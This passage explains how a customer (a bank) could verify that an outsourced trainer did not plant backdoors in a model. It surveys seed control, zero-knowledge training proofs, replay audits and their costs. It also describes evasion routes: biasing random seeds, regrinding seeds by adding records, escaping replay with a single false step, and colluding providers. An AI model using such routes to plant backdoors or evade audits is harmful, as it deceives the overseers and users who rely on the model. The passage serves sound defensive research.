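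The random-feature backdoor would pass, since it departs from honest training only in its random draws, and the problem is more general. Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) that a trainer who picks the random seed can bias the model while running the algorithm correctly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a trainer who starts from "random" weights that are already close to the network it wants. The bank could check whether the starting weights look random, but such statistical checks are loose enough for an attacker to exploit.

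Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies.

**The bank supplies the random numbers.** They become part of the training input, like the data. The bank can send a short seed for a public generator instead of billions of numbers.

**Snoogle proves that it sampled the random values correctly.** *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes choosing the examples in each training batch with a verifiable random function, which turns an input and a secret key into a random-looking number and a proof that anyone can check. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* instead derives the random seed from the dataset, so anyone who has the data can recompute the starting weights and the order of the examples.

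If the seed depends on the data, Snoogle could add a harmless record to get a new seed, and repeat this until it liked the result. This would not be enough to plant the random-feature key, because a key chosen in advance fits each honestly drawn unit about 2% of the time, and therefore fits all 1,000 units with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰. But Snoogle could still pick the most convenient of many honestly trained networks. Fixing the dataset before anyone knows the seed would prevent this.

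Several servers toss the coins together. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers open them and combine the strings bit by bit, writing 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If at least one server chose its string honestly, the result is random whatever the others did. Without the commitments, a server that saw the other strings first could choose its own to produce any result it liked.

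Public sources of randomness can play a similar role. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a beacon run by NIST that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Users can combine these with bits from other sources, and one truly random source is enough. They therefore don't have to trust NIST alone, which also standardized Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator suspected of containing a backdoor. The contract would have to name a future minute, because otherwise Snoogle could search past outputs for a convenient value.

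*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the trainer commit to both the data and the initial weights, so it can't change them later. Committing to the initial weights does not replace any of the above, because Snoogle can commit just as easily to weights that it drew using a key.

Tan and colleagues avoid the question of randomness by proving that the finished model is close to the optimal one, regardless of how the trainer found it. This works for convex problems, such as fitting a simple linear classifier, where any local minimum of the error is also the global minimum. Training a deep network is not a convex problem, so the method doesn't cover it.

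Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit. The remedies work when Snoogle supplies only computing power and the bank knows exactly what it wants computed. If the bank also relies on Snoogle to choose the architecture and algorithm, Snoogle could propose Checked and then prove that the network came from it.

### What verification costs

Cryptographic proofs give the strongest guarantee but require the most computation. *zkDL* (2023) proved one update of an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters in under a second. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves training by gradient descent one iteration at a time. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image classifier, so 10,000 iterations would take more than 100 days.

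By 2026 such proofs had reached larger models, but only for fine-tuning. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that the system VeriLoRA needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one training step on language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds a step, 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove and about four minutes to train. VeriLoRA covers low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. A backdoor in the original weights would remain, and the proof would still be valid.

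Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every update of a large language model. Their system instead proves that a committed model reaches a stated score on inputs that the auditor chose after the commitment. The main operations take 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But for the bank's purpose, this only proves the result of an accuracy test, which a model with an undetectable backdoor would also pass.

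Replaying parts of the training takes much less computation. Once the starting weights, the data and their order are fixed, two honest runs differ only by rounding errors. The auditor therefore doesn't have to compare the network with a wide distribution of honest ones, and can measure the false-alarm rate by repeating honest runs on different hardware.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check outsourced fine-tuning. The customer publishes the starting model, the data and all the seeds, and the provider commits to checkpoints during training. Auditors replay randomly chosen stretches and compare the gradients, which determine the next update. Su and colleagues measured how far honest gradients drift apart on ten kinds of graphics processor, and at most 0.43% of later honest steps fell outside that range. They then tripled the tolerance for actual use. None of the attacks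 they tried succeeded, including one that deliberately stayed within the tolerance. The method does not aim to catch deviations that don't visibly change the gradients.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) certifies complete training runs of language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. The trainer records a compact sketch of the weights at every step, and the system replays about 1% of the steps. The system almost always catches attacks that insert enough bad data to matter, because they affect many steps. If replay is the only check that would expose a false step, the chance of escaping detection is about 5% for an attack with 300 false steps and 99% for an attack with one, which might be all an attacker needs to write a backdoor into the weights by hand.

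*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending the same stretches of training to several cloud providers and comparing the results. In one experiment, half the providers each inserted a different backdoor, and the method identified 99.6% of them. It would be much less reliable if the dishonest providers agreed on one backdoor.

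In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose a system for the largest models, but nobody has built it yet. The trainer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training, devices on the network would record the traffic between machines, and an auditor would demand proofs for random samples. They estimate that a working prototype would take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. Checking 4,605 random entries of a result would almost certainly expose an error that affects 1% of them. If only one entry in a million were wrong, a sample of that size would catch an error about 0.5% of the time.

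| Method | Largest model | Reported cost | What the bank must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every update (*zkDL*) | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per update | Cryptographic assumptions |
| Proof of fine-tuning steps (VeriLoRA) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the training step | Cryptographic assumptions and an unverified original model |
| Replay of random stretches (Su and colleagues) | 4 billion | 14.3% more computing | An honest majority of auditors |
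| Sketches and replay of 1% of steps (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | A program on the trainer's machine that the trainer cannot alter |
| Proofs of random samples (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 405 billion, on paper | 2–10% more, estimated | Independent monitoring of the network traffic |

The bank needs a method that also fixes the random numbers. Su and colleagues make the seeds public, Liu and Sharma give the verifier the full starting state, and Jia and colleagues let the customer choose the starting weights. With the last two methods, the bank still has to make sure the starting state did not come from Snoogle.

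### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even if the bank chose the algorithm, certified the random numbers, and received a flawless proof that Snoogle had followed every instruction, the network could still contain a backdoor that came in with the data. If someone slipped doctored applications into the bank's records, a network trained honestly on them would learn from the doctored applications, and the proof would still be valid. Liu and Sharma's certificates let a verifier check whether a particular example was in the training data. This helps the bank investigate a record it already suspects, but doesn't help it work out which records to suspect.

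Most organisations fine-tune a model that somebody else trained, and a proof about the last 1,000 training steps does not cover the steps before them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues begin with pretraining because every later version of a model depends on it.

Naturally arising triggers also remain, because honest training produces them. A fully verified loan classifier may still favour sums ending in 37, and Snoogle may still sell that information.
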